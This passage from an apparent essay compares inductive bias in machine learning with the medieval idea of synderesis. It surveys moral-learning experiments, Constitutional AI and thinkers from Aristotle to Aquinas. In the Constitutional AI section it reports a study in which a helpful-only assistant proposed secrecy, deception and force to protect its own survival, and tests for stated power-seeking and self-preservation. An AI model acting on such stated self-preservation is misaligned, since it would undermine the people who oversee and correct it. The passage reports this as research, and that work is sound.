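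To test this, they wrote 50 short descriptions of acts, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. English-speaking Americans rated the acts from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and enjoyability. Other participants rated how similar each pair of acts was. Twenty language models also produced similarity ratings, whose correlation with the human similarity ratings ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. A simple learner used one of these sets of ratings while it practised on 25 of the acts for 1,000 turns. On each turn it chose one of ten acts and received roughly the score that people had given that act. Afterwards it had to choose among the other 25 acts without feedback.

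For morality, the correlation between how human-like a table was and how well the learner scored was 0.36 during practice and 0.63 on the unfamiliar acts. It rose to 0.77 when Wynn and colleagues compared the tables only on pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar act, as their theory predicts. The safety benefit during practice was less clear, because learners with more human-like tables chose slightly more acts that people had scored below 50. However, Wynn and colleagues report that these acts were mostly borderline and that the learners chose far fewer terrible ones.

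A control experiment replaced moral similarity with something silly, the number of characters in each description.

| Source of similarities | What the learner had to learn | Average score in practice | Bad acts in practice | Average score on unfamiliar acts | Bad unfamiliar acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Morality | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| Length of description | Morality | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |
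| People | Length of description | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 | 476 |
| Length of description | Length of description | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 | 531 |

The human table helped with human values, but the silly one worked better for the silly task, at least in practice, so the human table was not better overall.

This bias differs from a moral principle because it doesn't specify which acts are good. If the owner praised every theft and punished every kindness, $y_1$ and $y_2$ would change sign, and so would the prediction. The human table would be just as useful for learning those values. It probably has some moral content, though. People may rate two acts as similar partly because both are unfair, and nobody asked these participants to set fairness aside.

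Nine recent language models were also tested by having them choose acts directly, instead of supplying similarity judgments to a simple learner. They chose almost no bad acts, and the worst model averaged fewer than three. Among these models, the correlation between how human-like their similarity judgments were and their average score was only 0.1, presumably because they could already judge whether an act was good or bad, as well as how similar it was to others.

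### Verdicts from reading

Language models get many of those verdicts from text. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to use text in this way. It used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that has appeared in an American children's magazine since 1940. In each episode Gallant behaves properly and Goofus behaves badly in the same situation, so the character's name shows whether the behavior is good or bad. Frazier and colleagues took 1,387 sentences from 1995 to 2017, replaced the two names with pronouns, and trained several networks on half of them.

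One of these was BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of general text. It classified 61 per cent of the remaining sentences correctly before training on the comic and 91 per cent afterwards. An older type of network, without BERT's general training, reached 75 per cent. The two networks also differed in design, but the general training seems to have helped BERT learn a great deal from about 700 sentences.

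Frazier and colleagues hoped that the trained model could serve as a prior for other tasks, so they also tested it on plot summaries from science fiction and on *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of story plots. They report that it did adequately without further training and much better with a little. But to label the test examples, they told workers to consider whether each act would be surprising in its context. A villain opening fire on his enemies is unsurprising, so this instruction blurs the distinction between a norm and a mere regularity. They also had to apply values they already held to remove overtly racist or misogynistic plots from *Plotto*, which reduced it from 1,462 plots to 900.

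Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, did without human labels. They used *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have had no training as assistants. Their method was an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization, which other researchers had published in 2025. It starts by giving a few moral questions random answers. It then proposes answers to further questions, revises earlier ones, and looks for a set with a high score:

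$$\text{score} \approx \sum_i \log P(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{question}_i,\ \text{all the other answers}) - \text{penalty for contradictions}$$

The probabilities come from the base model. If the model gives an answer a 90 per cent chance based on the other answers, that answer lowers the set's score by about 0.1 points, while an answer given a 10 per cent chance lowers it by 2.3. The search therefore favours answers that can be predicted from one another. The second term excludes contradictions, such as ranking A above B and B above A.

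The moral questions came from ETHICS, a collection of short scenarios that English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain had judged.

| Questions | Base model | Correct when asked directly | Correct after the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday morality | Llama-3.1-8B | 65% | 86% |
| Everyday morality | Mistral-7B | 67% | 96% |
| Duties and fairness | Llama-3.1-8B | About 58% | About 80% |
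| Utilitarian | Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarian | Mistral-7B | 49% | 60% |
| Utilitarian | Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 82% |

On a second collection, all four models that Alizadeh and colleagues tested reached at least 81 per cent, better than the chatbot versions of the same models. Models they fine-tuned on these self-generated answers did about as well as those they fine-tuned on human answers.

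Alizadeh and colleagues think the utilitarian questions are hard because they require the model to weigh consequences for many people. Their sample question doesn't fit this explanation. It is whether an afternoon of hide-and-seek is more pleasant when the little brother giggles or when he gets tired enough to nap without whining. Close comparisons like this would be hard even if the model didn't have to add up consequences.

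The search also reduced the rate at which models denied human rights to particular groups, from 12 per cent for base models and 10 per cent for chatbots to 4 per cent. Some of those denials may have been accurate, since a statement such as "Poor people are equal before the law" expresses a principle that many countries do not meet in practice. The models made fewer errors when the statements were about what rights people *should* have.

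No human labelled the examples, but the method still relied on human judgments. Reversing every verdict in a set of answers could leave it just as free of contradictions, so coherence alone cannot determine which acts are wrong. The model must have learned that from text in which people use the word "wrong". The ETHICS dataset also excludes scenarios on which its raters disagreed, so a high score shows agreement with a majority on fairly easy cases. The scenarios have been public since 2020, and the models may have been trained on some of them. Alizadeh and colleagues also warn that the algorithm seems to work only for concepts that are already prominent in the base model.

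A base model has a moral prior of this kind before it is trained in ethics, but it learned that prior from millions of opinions about right and wrong. Human drives such as disgust and sympathy are innate, and natural selection shaped them through their effects on survival and reproduction. The model's prior is therefore more like what a well-read adult brings to a new job than what a baby is born with.

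An advantage of this is that the model can supply views about tipping or divorce that no baby could have. But it can also absorb the prejudices of the people who wrote its training text, and it learns to imitate villains, as the research on emergent misalignment shows. To turn the model's judgements into behaviour, Alizadeh and colleagues trained a second model to score answers by the self-generated labels, then used those scores as the reward for an assistant. The resulting assistant won 71.7 per cent of its comparisons with one trained in the same way on human labels.

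### Transferring a prior by practice

A designer has little control over what a model learns from a large part of the internet. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023; journal version 2025) offer a more deliberate way to give a model priors, called *inductive bias distillation*, which they tested on language.

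The researchers first expressed the bias they wanted as a Bayesian model. The model builds artificial languages from a few basic operations, such as joining two pieces or repeating one, and gives a higher probability to languages that need fewer operations. They then drew many languages at random from this model and trained a network on them by *meta-learning*, which adjusts a network's starting weights so that it will learn later tasks faster. In each of 25,000 rounds, they trained a copy of the network on some strings from one language and tested it on other strings from the same language. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would do better.

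On 56 new languages, this network performed nearly as well as the Bayesian model, whereas an ordinary network needed about ten times as many examples to match that model. McCoy and Griffiths's network took at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian model takes between a minute and a week. They could therefore try it on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children, too many for the Bayesian model to handle.

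The distilled bias helped more when the network saw less English. *Perplexity* is lower when a network predicts the next word better. With all the data, the largest networks had a perplexity of 19.67 with the bias and 19.75 without it. With only a thirty-second of the data, small networks had a perplexity of 51.2 with the bias and 57.4 without it. A useful bias should help most when data is scarce, because the learner relies on it most then. The bias did not transfer as well to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models.

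*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method does not transfer a prior at all. A Bayesian learner applies its prior throughout learning, so an improbable hypothesis always needs a better fit to the data to make up for its improbability. Meta-learning only gives the network a good starting point, and nothing in its later training keeps it there. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued for longer, the network increasingly memorised its examples and got worse at predicting new strings.

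They also questioned the original test, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings in each language. In one language, each string is some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. A learner that has grasped the rule should stop at the right number of Bs, however many As there are.

| Strings in training | Most As in any training string | Most As the network could match |
| --- | --- | --- |
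| 10 | 4 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 |

The Bayesian model learned the rule itself from 1,000 strings and would never miscount. The network always miscounted eventually, even with ten thousand times as many examples. A network that has seen at most four As and can match 51 clearly has a useful inductive bias, but Well and colleagues are right that this bias does not persist as a prior would. They examined only one of the 40 networks that McCoy and Griffiths had published, though they expect the others to behave similarly.

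Nobody in this exchange tried the method on norms, but the child's lessons about the nurse show how it might work. Suppose a designer wants to give a network a prior without writing it into the weights by hand. The designer draws rules at random, with consent, harm, counting and patchwork rules in the proportions 12 to 4 to 3 to 1. In each round, the network sees verdicts on six kinds of act and has to predict the verdicts on the other two. Given the child's six verdicts, it will predict best by giving the injection a 75 per cent chance of being allowed, as a Bayesian learner with that prior does.

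Someone has to write the prior into the sampler. For real norms, the sampler would need to produce whole moral codes, with exceptions for self-defence much more often than exceptions for boats. The 68 candidate norms of Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan would be a modest beginning. Examples would also be hard to produce. The rule for an artificial language generates its own strings, but "keep your promises" does not generate situations in which people make promises, break them or release one another from them. A language model could write those situations, but this would also introduce the model's own moral prior.

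Well and colleagues' objection would also matter more for norms than for strings of letters. A network that does well on the 25 most frequent moral situations may know that hitting people is wrong and that thanking them is polite. But people mainly want a moral prior for rare situations, and a network could lose that prior after long training on ordinary ones.

### One principle or many

Designers can also write down what they want in plain English. In *Constitutional AI*, a method from the AI company Anthropic, one model writes two answers to a question, and a second model chooses between them according to a written principle. A third, the *preference model*, learns from many such choices to score answers. Reinforcement learning then trains an assistant to give answers that score highly. The assistant doesn't need to see the principle, which affects it only through these scores.

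In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) asked how detailed such a list of principles has to be. They were worried about a problem that ordinary human feedback had not fixed. When they asked an assistant trained only to be helpful what it would do if others might take something essential to its survival, it proposed secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. They do not claim that the assistant wanted to survive, but they thought such statements could become dangerous once models guided real actions.

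Their narrow constitution had four principles for each of five traits: stated desires for power, self-preservation, self-replication and an identity of its own, and a taste for risk. The broad constitution said roughly "do what's best for humanity" and mentioned none of the traits. They trained a preference model with 175 billion parameters on each constitution. They tested the narrow one on nine sets of 1,000 questions, with a risky answer and a harmless one for each question. One question asked whether the model would say that it ought to shape politics and the economy to serve its own goals.

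The broad constitution worked nearly as well as the narrow one on the traits. The preference model that Kundu and colleagues trained on it also detected ordinary harmful answers better than one they trained on human feedback. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant almost as helpful and harmless as one whose constitution explicitly targeted harm, and it expressed less desire for power. But only the largest models could generalise from such a short constitution, and detailed principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

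This is the most direct evidence so far that a general principle can produce specific norms in a machine. The broad constitution had no rule against seeking power, yet the assistant mostly learned to say it did not want power. The principle was not the only influence, because Kundu and colleagues had already partly trained the assistant to be helpful, and its later training still included human feedback about helpfulness.

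More importantly, the model that applied the principle was trained on an enormous amount of human writing. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains, such a model fills in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data. It may favour the perspectives best represented there, and this bias may be hard to notice before people start using the system. A model trained only on books like *Plotto*, with the offensive plots left in, could apply the same principle sincerely and approve of quite different conduct.

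The nurse's case shows how much the principle "do what's best for humanity" leaves unspecified. Taken literally, it would allow her to inject a man who refused, if this protected enough other people. Most readers would say that respect for consent is part of what is best for humanity, and a language model would probably agree, because it was trained on text by many people who think so. But then the model's respect for consent would come from that text, and the principle would determine which part of what it had learned to use.

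The experiment does not show whether the model derived a norm or remembered it. Human writing is full of warnings about machines that seek power, so a model told to serve humanity could simply recall them. A better test would remove all discussion of some norm from a model's training data and see whether the model could reconstruct the norm from the general principle and ordinary facts. The failure of smaller models fits either explanation, since they know less and also reason less well.

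Even a perfect reasoner could not derive every specific norm from a general principle. "Return what you borrowed" might follow from "harm no one" and some facts about how people rely on their property. But local custom determines when a borrowed book is due and whether a neighbour may borrow a ladder without asking. General principles seem to suffice only for a learner that already knows a good deal about how people live, and so has the kind of prior that reading provides.

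### Justifying the choice

With all of these methods, someone has to decide what the machine's bias should be. Wynn and colleagues chose whose sense of similarity to use, Frazier and colleagues chose a comic and deleted some plots, and anyone who distilled norms would have to write the sampler. Stenseke argues that such choices need a moral justification, and that showing the machine learns well does not provide one. He doubts whether machines trained this way can produce new moral insight, since they only filter the data they are given through the biases they are given. He compares them to moral theories that take their rules from God or the law, because the machines' designers also assume that they already have the answers.

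In the experiments above, a judgement counts as good if it matches those of human raters, so the results can justify a bias only as far as the raters are right. The collection on which Alizadeh and colleagues' models reached 81 per cent is meant only to record what its contributors think, not what is right. If the contributors came from a society that accepted slavery, matching their judgements would not make a model's judgements good.

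Statistics cannot fill this gap either. *C3AI* (2025) describes a method for reducing a long constitution to its most informative and robust principles. The method cut 58 principles from Anthropic to 15, and the shorter list is easier to inspect and discuss. But four of the 15 concern sensitivity to culture or tradition, and no measure of robustness can determine whether that is too many.

A designer might instead trust a bias because it comes from norms that have lasted. Stenseke calls this "optimistic conservatism", the hope that conventions exist for good reasons. Some do, but a bad convention can also survive because nobody gains by being the first to break it. A prior learned from text inherits this problem on a large scale, since the text mostly records what people accept. It also records their objections, such as abolitionist arguments made while slavery was still legal, so a model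 trained on a wide range of text has some material for criticising the majority. Whether the model uses that material depends on what its later training rewards.

People can at least read written principles and object to them. For this reason, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests that methods like Constitutional AI could make alignment more democratic. This works better for detailed constitutions than for short ones. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a short constitution leaves important moral questions to a model whose workings are opaque, so the public could vote for "do what's best for humanity" without any say in how the model interprets it.

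## Classical accounts of implicit practical knowledge

Long before anyone studied learning scientifically, philosophers asked how people apply general principles to particular cases. Different ancient and medieval writers traced people's largely unspoken knowledge of right and wrong to perception, shared concepts, feelings, or a grasp of first principles that nobody can lose.

### Experience, preconceptions and sprouts

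At the end of the *Posterior Analytics* (II.19), Aristotle asks how we come to know first principles, the starting points of proof, which have no proof themselves. He thinks it absurd that we could have had such exact knowledge since birth without noticing. He holds that we are born with perception. Some animals retain what they perceive, and in humans many memories of the same thing form experience, from which the mind grasps what the cases have in common. Aristotle compares this to an army in flight, where one soldier stops, then another, until the whole line has re-formed. The comparison doesn't explain why the mind settles on one common feature rather than another, and Aristotle says only that the soul is the kind of thing that can do this.

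In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (II.1), Aristotle argues that virtue depends on experience, and that the virtues arise in us neither by nature nor against it. A stone falls by nature, and nobody could train it to rise by throwing it upwards ten thousand times. But people become just by doing just things, as builders learn to build by building, and bad practice makes bad builders. Nature provides only the ability to acquire virtue. A good upbringing and long experience can then produce a *phronimos*, a person of practical wisdom, who sees what a situation requires without working it out from a rule.

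Epictetus, a Stoic who taught around AD 100, thought that everyone already has general concepts such as the good and justice. In *Discourses* 1.22 he calls them preconceptions and claims that they never conflict with one another. Everybody assumes that the good is beneficial and worth pursuing, and that justice is admirable. People disagree when they apply these concepts. Jews, Syrians, Egyptians and Romans all put holiness before everything else, but they disagree about whether it is holy to eat pork. For Epictetus, education means learning to apply preconceptions to particular cases. He may be overrating the agreement, because if "good" just means "worth pursuing", two people can agree that the good is worth pursuing without agreeing that any particular thing is good.

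Mencius, a Confucian of the fourth century BC, argues that anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion (2A6). They would not feel this to win favour with the parents or praise from the neighbours, or because they disliked the child's cries. The argument depends on the surprise, which leaves no time to think about rewards. Mencius calls compassion the sprout of benevolence, shame the sprout of righteousness, deference the sprout of propriety, and the sense of right and wrong the sprout of wisdom. He says people have these four sprouts as they have four limbs, but must cultivate them, and that someone who doesn't will be unable even to look after his own parents. He does not claim that everyone would run to the well. The story is much better evidence for compassion than for the other three sprouts.

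### From Jerome's eagle to Philip's syllogism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Conscience* traces the medieval theory of *synderesis* to Jerome's commentary on Ezekiel's vision of four creatures, each with the faces of a man, a lion, an ox and an eagle. Jerome reported that most readers matched the first three faces to Plato's three parts of the soul: reason, spirit and appetite. They took the eagle to stand for something above these that corrects them when they go wrong, a "spark of conscience" that survived even in Cain. The word for it in medieval manuscripts is *synderesis*, which most scholars now consider a corruption of *syneidesis*, the ordinary Greek word for conscience.

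But Jerome later writes that some people have lost their conscience, and their shame with it. Medieval readers concluded that he was describing two things, one that people can lose and one that they can't. Peter Lombard alluded to the passage in his *Sentences*, a twelfth-century theology textbook. Aspiring masters of theology soon had to lecture on the book, so for generations leading philosophers had to say what synderesis was. Whatever its origin, the distinction was useful because it offered an explanation of how people who know right from wrong can be sincerely mistaken about what to do.

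Stephen Langton, an English theologian teaching in Paris, took an important step in about 1204 by limiting synderesis to general principles. Reason deals with particular cases, so it is reason that goes wrong and reason that feels remorse. Philip the Chancellor, who wrote the first treatise on synderesis and conscience in the 1220s, described synderesis as an innate disposition of the will towards what is good without qualification. Conscience is what results when someone applies a general principle to a case, and Philip's example shows how it can fail:

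1. Synderesis: we must execute anyone who pretends to be the Son of God.
2. Reason: this man Christ is only pretending to be the Son of God.
3. Conscience: therefore we must execute him.

This is a *practical syllogism*, an argument from a general standard and a description of the case to a conclusion about what to do. Philip considers the first line true and the reasoning valid. In his view, the verdict is terribly wrong only because the second line is false.

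Philip thinks synderesis cannot err, but few readers today would accept the first line of his example, which looks like one community's law against blasphemy. If a learned theologian could mistake such a law for an infallible principle, people cannot identify the principles of synderesis just by how obvious they seem.

### Bonaventure's division

Bonaventure, a Franciscan who lectured on the *Sentences* in Paris from 1250 to 1252, placed conscience in the intellect and synderesis in the will. In his account, conscience judges what is right, and synderesis is a natural bias towards wanting what is morally good.

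Bonaventure made conscience partly innate to reconcile St Paul, who wrote that the moral law is written on people's hearts, with Aristotle, who compared the mind to a blank slate. In his account, people have an innate ability, which he calls a natural light, to see that the precept "Honour your father and mother" is true. But the concepts "father" and "mother" come from the senses, and a child has to learn from experience that her own parents are John and Mary. Other precepts also require instruction. Nobody could work out from "Obey God" that God wanted the Jews to avoid pork, so God had to tell them.

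This compromise allows a great deal of learning, but the natural light must still contribute some moral content of its own, in addition to recognising what follows from the meanings of words. Unlike "bachelors are unmarried", "Honour your father and mother" is not true by definition. Someone can understand every word of the precept and still doubt that a cruel father deserves honour.

Bonaventure thinks that synderesis survives even in the most vicious people, though it may have no effect on them. Ignorance can blind a person, pleasure can distract him, and obstinacy can harden him until he no longer feels the pull of the good. Synderesis as he describes it is more like Mencius's sprouts than like a principle, since it moves people without specifying what they should do.

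### Aquinas on synderesis and conscience

Thomas Aquinas, a Dominican and Bonaventure's contemporary, placed both synderesis and conscience in the intellect. In the article of his *Summa theologiae* entitled *Whether synderesis is a special power of the soul*, he calls synderesis a natural *habit* (Latin *habitus*), meaning a settled disposition, such as a mathematician's command of geometry. He argues that all reasoning has to start from something not reached by reasoning. In theoretical matters, people start from truths such as "every whole is greater than its part", which they accept as soon as they understand the words. Reasoning about what to do also needs starting points, and synderesis is the disposition by which people hold them. The most general of these is that we should do good and avoid evil.

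| Task | Bonaventure | Aquinas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing that the first principles are true | Conscience, in the intellect | Synderesis, in the intellect |
| Applying them to a case | Conscience, with the help of acquired knowledge | Conscience, as an act of the intellect |
| Wanting what is good | Synderesis, in the will | A natural appetite in the will |

The two men therefore disagreed partly about names. Aquinas's entry in the last row comes from a passage that McGovern quotes in *A Key to Understanding Natural Law in Aquinas*.

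McGovern stresses that the disposition is innate but the principles are not. A baby does not know that it should avoid evil, because it has no concept of evil. Aquinas agrees in *Question Sixteen* of his *Disputed Questions on Truth* that people must know good and evil before synderesis can incline them towards good and away from evil. McGovern offers Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy, as a test case. When Keller first understood that the letters her teacher traced on her hand stood for things, she realised that she had been wrong to throw down her doll in a temper, and wept with what she later described as her first remorse. The story fits McGovern's reading but is weak evidence for an innate disposition, because Keller had lived for years in a family that presumably reacted when she broke things.

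Aquinas's argument that synderesis never errs is also open to question. He reasons that everything that changes depends on something that does not, and that if people could be wrong about first principles, they could be certain of nothing that followed from them. He concludes that upright conduct requires a principle of "unwavering integrity". This establishes that moral certainty would need a fixed point, but a sceptic could accept the whole argument and still deny that people have moral certainty.

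Conscience is fallible. In the *Summa* article *Whether conscience be a power?*, Aquinas defines it as the act of applying knowledge to what we do. It can testify that we did something, tell us that we should or should not do it, or accuse or excuse us afterwards. *Question Seventeen* of the *Disputed Questions* sets out how a person can go wrong even though synderesis is right:

| Where the mistake occurs | Example |
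| --- | --- |
| A false belief about God's law | Heretics think that God forbids oaths |
| A false belief about human norms | Someone misunderstands what the civil law counts as just |
| Faulty reasoning | The premises are true but the conclusion does not follow |
| The choice itself | A man judges that he should not sleep with a certain woman, then does so for the pleasure |

In the last case the man's conscience is right, but he acts against it. Aquinas thinks that conscience cannot err when the particular judgement merely repeats the general one. Nobody can sincerely conclude "Some evil should be done", just as nobody can think that this whole is smaller than its part.

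Aquinas can always protect synderesis from a counterexample, because he can blame a moral error on so many other things. He says that heretics who feel no remorse still know it is wrong to disbelieve what God has said, and are mistaken only about what God has said. This explanation may be correct, but he could give a similar one for any moral disagreement, so no observation of people's moral errors could show that synderesis had failed.

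According to Aquinas, a mistaken conscience binds a person for as long as he has it. He compares conscience to a Roman proconsul who is the only channel for the emperor's orders. Someone who defies the proconsul is, as far as he knows, defying the emperor, even if the proconsul is lying. But obeying a false conscience does not make an act right. It excuses a person only if he was not responsible for his ignorance, as when a man sleeps with another man's wife, honestly believing she is his own. Bonaventure was stricter, and held that anyone whose conscience contradicts God's law must correct it instead of following it.

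In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham kept the concept of conscience but dropped synderesis, an innate disposition that supplies moral principles. One likely reason is that he thought people acquire habits only by repeating acts, which would make an innate habit a contradiction. He still believed that some moral principles are self-evident, such as that we should avoid every blameworthy evil. Others, he thought, come from experience, such as that soothing words are the way to calm an angry man. The practical syllogism works equally well with either kind of principle, so it does not by itself require synderesis.

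### Two routes from principle to norm

The precept "do good and avoid evil" is too general to determine when someone should pay a debt. In the *Summa* article *Whether every human law is derived from the natural law?*, Aquinas describes two ways of deriving more specific norms.

The first is *deduction*, which resembles proof in the sciences. For example, we can conclude from "Do harm to no one" that we must not kill. The second is *determination*, which resembles a craftsman's work. A builder must give a house some particular shape, and the general idea of a house doesn't specify one. Likewise, natural law requires that wrongdoers be punished but leaves the penalty to lawmakers. Norms that people reach by deduction keep some of the authority of natural law, while those they reach by determination have only the authority of human law and settle matters that were previously indifferent.

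One town may fine thieves and another imprison them without either having reasoned badly. Aquinas calls such choices determinations and leaves them to the judgement of experienced and prudent people, who may see what is best without being able to prove it.

Deduction is less straightforward than Aquinas's example suggests. Getting from "Do harm to no one" to "Do not kill" requires the premise that killing someone harms him, which is easy to accept. But punishment also harms people, and Aquinas's natural law requires it. He also accepted capital punishment. He must therefore define "harm" to exclude what people deserve, or let the requirement to punish limit the rule against harm. Either way, the deduction relies on a view about justice that "Do harm to no one" does not express.

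His case of the deposit, in question 94 of the same part of the *Summa*, shows that even a good deduction can have exceptions. We should act according to reason, and it follows that we should return goods that someone has left in our care. This is right in most cases, but if the owner wants his goods back to fight against our country, returning them would be harmful and therefore unreasonable.

A valid deduction from true premises never has a false conclusion, so "always return deposits" cannot follow from "act according to reason" alone. The missing premise is that returning deposits is reasonable, which is true only for the most part. When the owner is planning a war, this premise fails but the first principle still holds, so acting according to reason means keeping the goods.

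Aquinas adds that a norm fails more often as it becomes more detailed, for example if it specifies how the return must be made or with what guarantee. If a norm had five such details, and each independently suited 95 per cent of cases, the norm would suit about 77 per cent ($0.95^5 \approx 0.77$).

People can also lose the more detailed norms entirely. Aquinas cites Julius Caesar's report that the ancient Germans saw nothing wrong with theft, and he attributes such errors to passion, bad habits and corrupt customs. But he maintains that the most general principles remain in everyone.

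### Does synderesis make ethics rigid?

Celano (2013), in *The Foundation of Moral Reasoning*, argues that ethics lost something when medieval writers adopted the idea of synderesis. Aristotle's standard was the wise person, whose decisions were right even though they didn't follow from a fixed rule, and who could judge when even killing or deception served a nobler end. Plato had looked to an eternal standard, and Cicero passed on to the Middle Ages the idea of a natural law that is the same in Rome and Athens. Aquinas then placed the principles of that law in synderesis, an innate habit that lets everyone recognise universal commands regardless of upbringing. Celano concludes that the wise person can no longer decide what the best life is, because natural law already determines it.

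Holdsworth (2016), in *Aquinas and the Natural Habit of Synderesis*, thinks that this reverses Aquinas's view, and that synderesis makes flexible reasoning possible. The first principle is only that people should do good. They discover what is good for them by noticing their natural inclinations, such as those to stay alive, to raise children and to use their reason. On her reading, they work out the natural law from self-knowledge instead of receiving it as a list of divine orders. She also points out that Aristotle doesn't explain how the wise person could become wise without any principles to start from.

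Her defence is weakest where it appeals to inclinations. Aquinas believed that people also have an innate tendency towards evil, so someone who looks inward will find both good and bad inclinations. He assigns the evil tendency to the lower part of the soul, which is joined to the body, but the desires to stay alive and to have children are bodily too. He also answers that inclinations belong to the natural law to the extent that reason governs them. But reason must then already have a way to tell good inclinations from bad ones, which the inclinations were meant to provide.

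The deposit case favours Holdsworth on rigidity, because the person holding the goods has to judge what returning them would do, much as Aristotle's wise person would. Celano can cite Aquinas's claim that someone whose conscience tells him to avoid adultery cannot change his mind without sin, which leaves no room for a wise exception. But this distinguishes Aquinas from Aristotle less sharply than Celano needs, since the *Nicomachean Ethics* (II.6) also treats adultery, theft and murder as always wrong. Such bans also depend on premises beyond synderesis, about marriage, property or God's law, and people could hold those premises just as firmly without believing in synderesis.

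McGovern claims less certainty than Holdsworth. Thomists have traditionally held that several precepts are self-evident to everyone, including those about preserving one's life and bringing up children. Because honourable people disagree so much about such matters, McGovern suggests limiting this claim to the first precept, that we should do good and avoid evil. He also denies that anyone can settle moral questions with certainty by deduction from this precept, and relies on the virtues for good judgement in particular cases.

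This makes synderesis flexible but gives it very little content. Philip's principle about false claims to divinity was specific enough to be used to condemn a man, so it could be wrong. McGovern's is hard to dispute because it rules out nothing in particular. Telling Caesar's Germans to avoid evil would not persuade them to give up theft, since they would already agree that evil should be avoided. A visitor would have to show them how theft harms its victims, which they could also learn by being robbed themselves.

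## Where the comparison between synderesis and inductive bias fails

A principle that everyone already accepts, but that settles no particular case, looks a lot like what computer scientists call an inductive bias. Very few people have written about the resemblance. *Marc Hauser* (2006), a Panda's Thumb blog post on the theory of moral grammar, notes "significant overlap" with Aquinas's natural law but doesn't pursue it. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) finds all five of its proposed values in one short passage of Aquinas but doesn't use his account of how people know them. Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, asks whether a machine could acquire virtues. The comparison below is therefore mostly new. The writers it names supply particular steps, but none has defended the whole argument.

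### What the two have in common

Aquinas thought that reasoning about what to do must start from something that reasoning did not supply. Mitchell similarly argued that learners cannot generalise from examples alone. Synderesis and inductive bias are both present before the judgements they shape.

Both also need concepts from experience. A baby has no idea of evil to avoid, and a network that favours simple rules has nothing to apply this preference to until it has learned some features. (The machine that judged the nurse is an exception, because its designer supplied the three features.)

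Finally, synderesis and inductive bias both leave specific norms open, but in the example of the child's six verdicts, the inductive bias did more to settle what the nurse may do. A preference for short rules, which has no moral content, eliminated two of the four rules that fitted the verdicts. The first precept of natural law, "Do good and avoid evil", eliminated none, because someone who follows any of the four will believe she is avoiding evil.

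### Knowledge and blind spots

For Aquinas, synderesis is knowledge, so whatever it holds is true. In his *Disputed Questions on Truth* (*De veritate*), he allows that synderesis errs "in a sense" when conscience misapplies it, but says it never errs about universal principles. An inductive bias only makes a learner favour some hypotheses, and these may be false.

A bias can even favour a hypothesis that fits the data worse. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shapes AI systems, describes a theory on which a Bayesian learner sometimes prefers a simpler, less accurate model to an accurate but more complex one. Roughly, a learner with $n$ examples favours the kind of solution with the lowest value of

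$$nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where $L$ is the average error per example and $\lambda$ measures complexity. Suppose that "never inject anyone who refuses" has a complexity of 5. A better rule, which makes an exception for delirious patients in an emergency, has a complexity of 20 and an average error that is lower by 0.01. The learner will then favour the cruder rule until it has seen about 14,000 examples. *You Are What You Eat* warns that this kind of bias could lead a system learning human values to simplistic and dangerous alternatives.

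One answer is that synderesis avoids error because it has very little content, and that learners can start from equally safe assumptions. For instance, a machine might start with the assumption that no act is both allowed and wrong, which nobody would want it to give up.

But being unable to doubt a principle is different from knowing that it is true. If the designer leaves out the feature for agreement, the machine cannot represent the idea that consent matters, so it cannot consider whether it does. Aquinas believed that people accept first principles because they see that they are true. Modern Thomists make a similar claim about human thought in general. The Lyceum Institute's *Consensus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes human knowing as the act of a living subject "ordered to immaterial, universal truth", and denies that scaled-up pattern recognition can replicate it. A sceptic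 will ask how anyone can tell whether she sees that a principle is true or merely cannot doubt it. Philip the Chancellor's confidence that blasphemers should be executed suggests that the two are hard to tell apart.

### Principles as premises

Synderesis supplies the first premise of a practical syllogism. People can state this principle, argue from it and ask whether it applies. ThinkND's *Obstacles to Moral Action* reports José Torralba's point that Aquinas adopted the philosopher Averroes's definition of a *habitus* as "that which one uses at will". A person can therefore draw on synderesis or ignore it. The agent that ran past the coin had no such choice about its bias. It never reasoned that rules about direction are better than rules about coins. Training reached one solution more easily than the other, so the agent had no principle to consult or reject.

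This contrast is weaker if synderesis isn't a statement either. McGovern thinks only the disposition is innate, and Chalmers's thesis discusses whether synderesis provides moral content or only a context for moral thought. The moral grammar is an intermediate case. Its principles have moral content, but Marc Hauser, quoted in The Panda's Thumb, calls them "unconscious and inaccessible". A psychologist might infer such a principle from people's judgements, but those people could not use it as a premise.

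Written constitutions come closer to synderesis. In Kundu and colleagues' experiment, the model that compared answers could reason from the principle, while the assistant learned only from the scores. The same principle can therefore be a premise for one model and produce only a bias in another. Groff and Symons make a similar point in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* about Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained to follow 19 rules, such as not pretending to have a body. They note that the rules shaped Sparrow's training, but that Sparrow does not deliberate about them.

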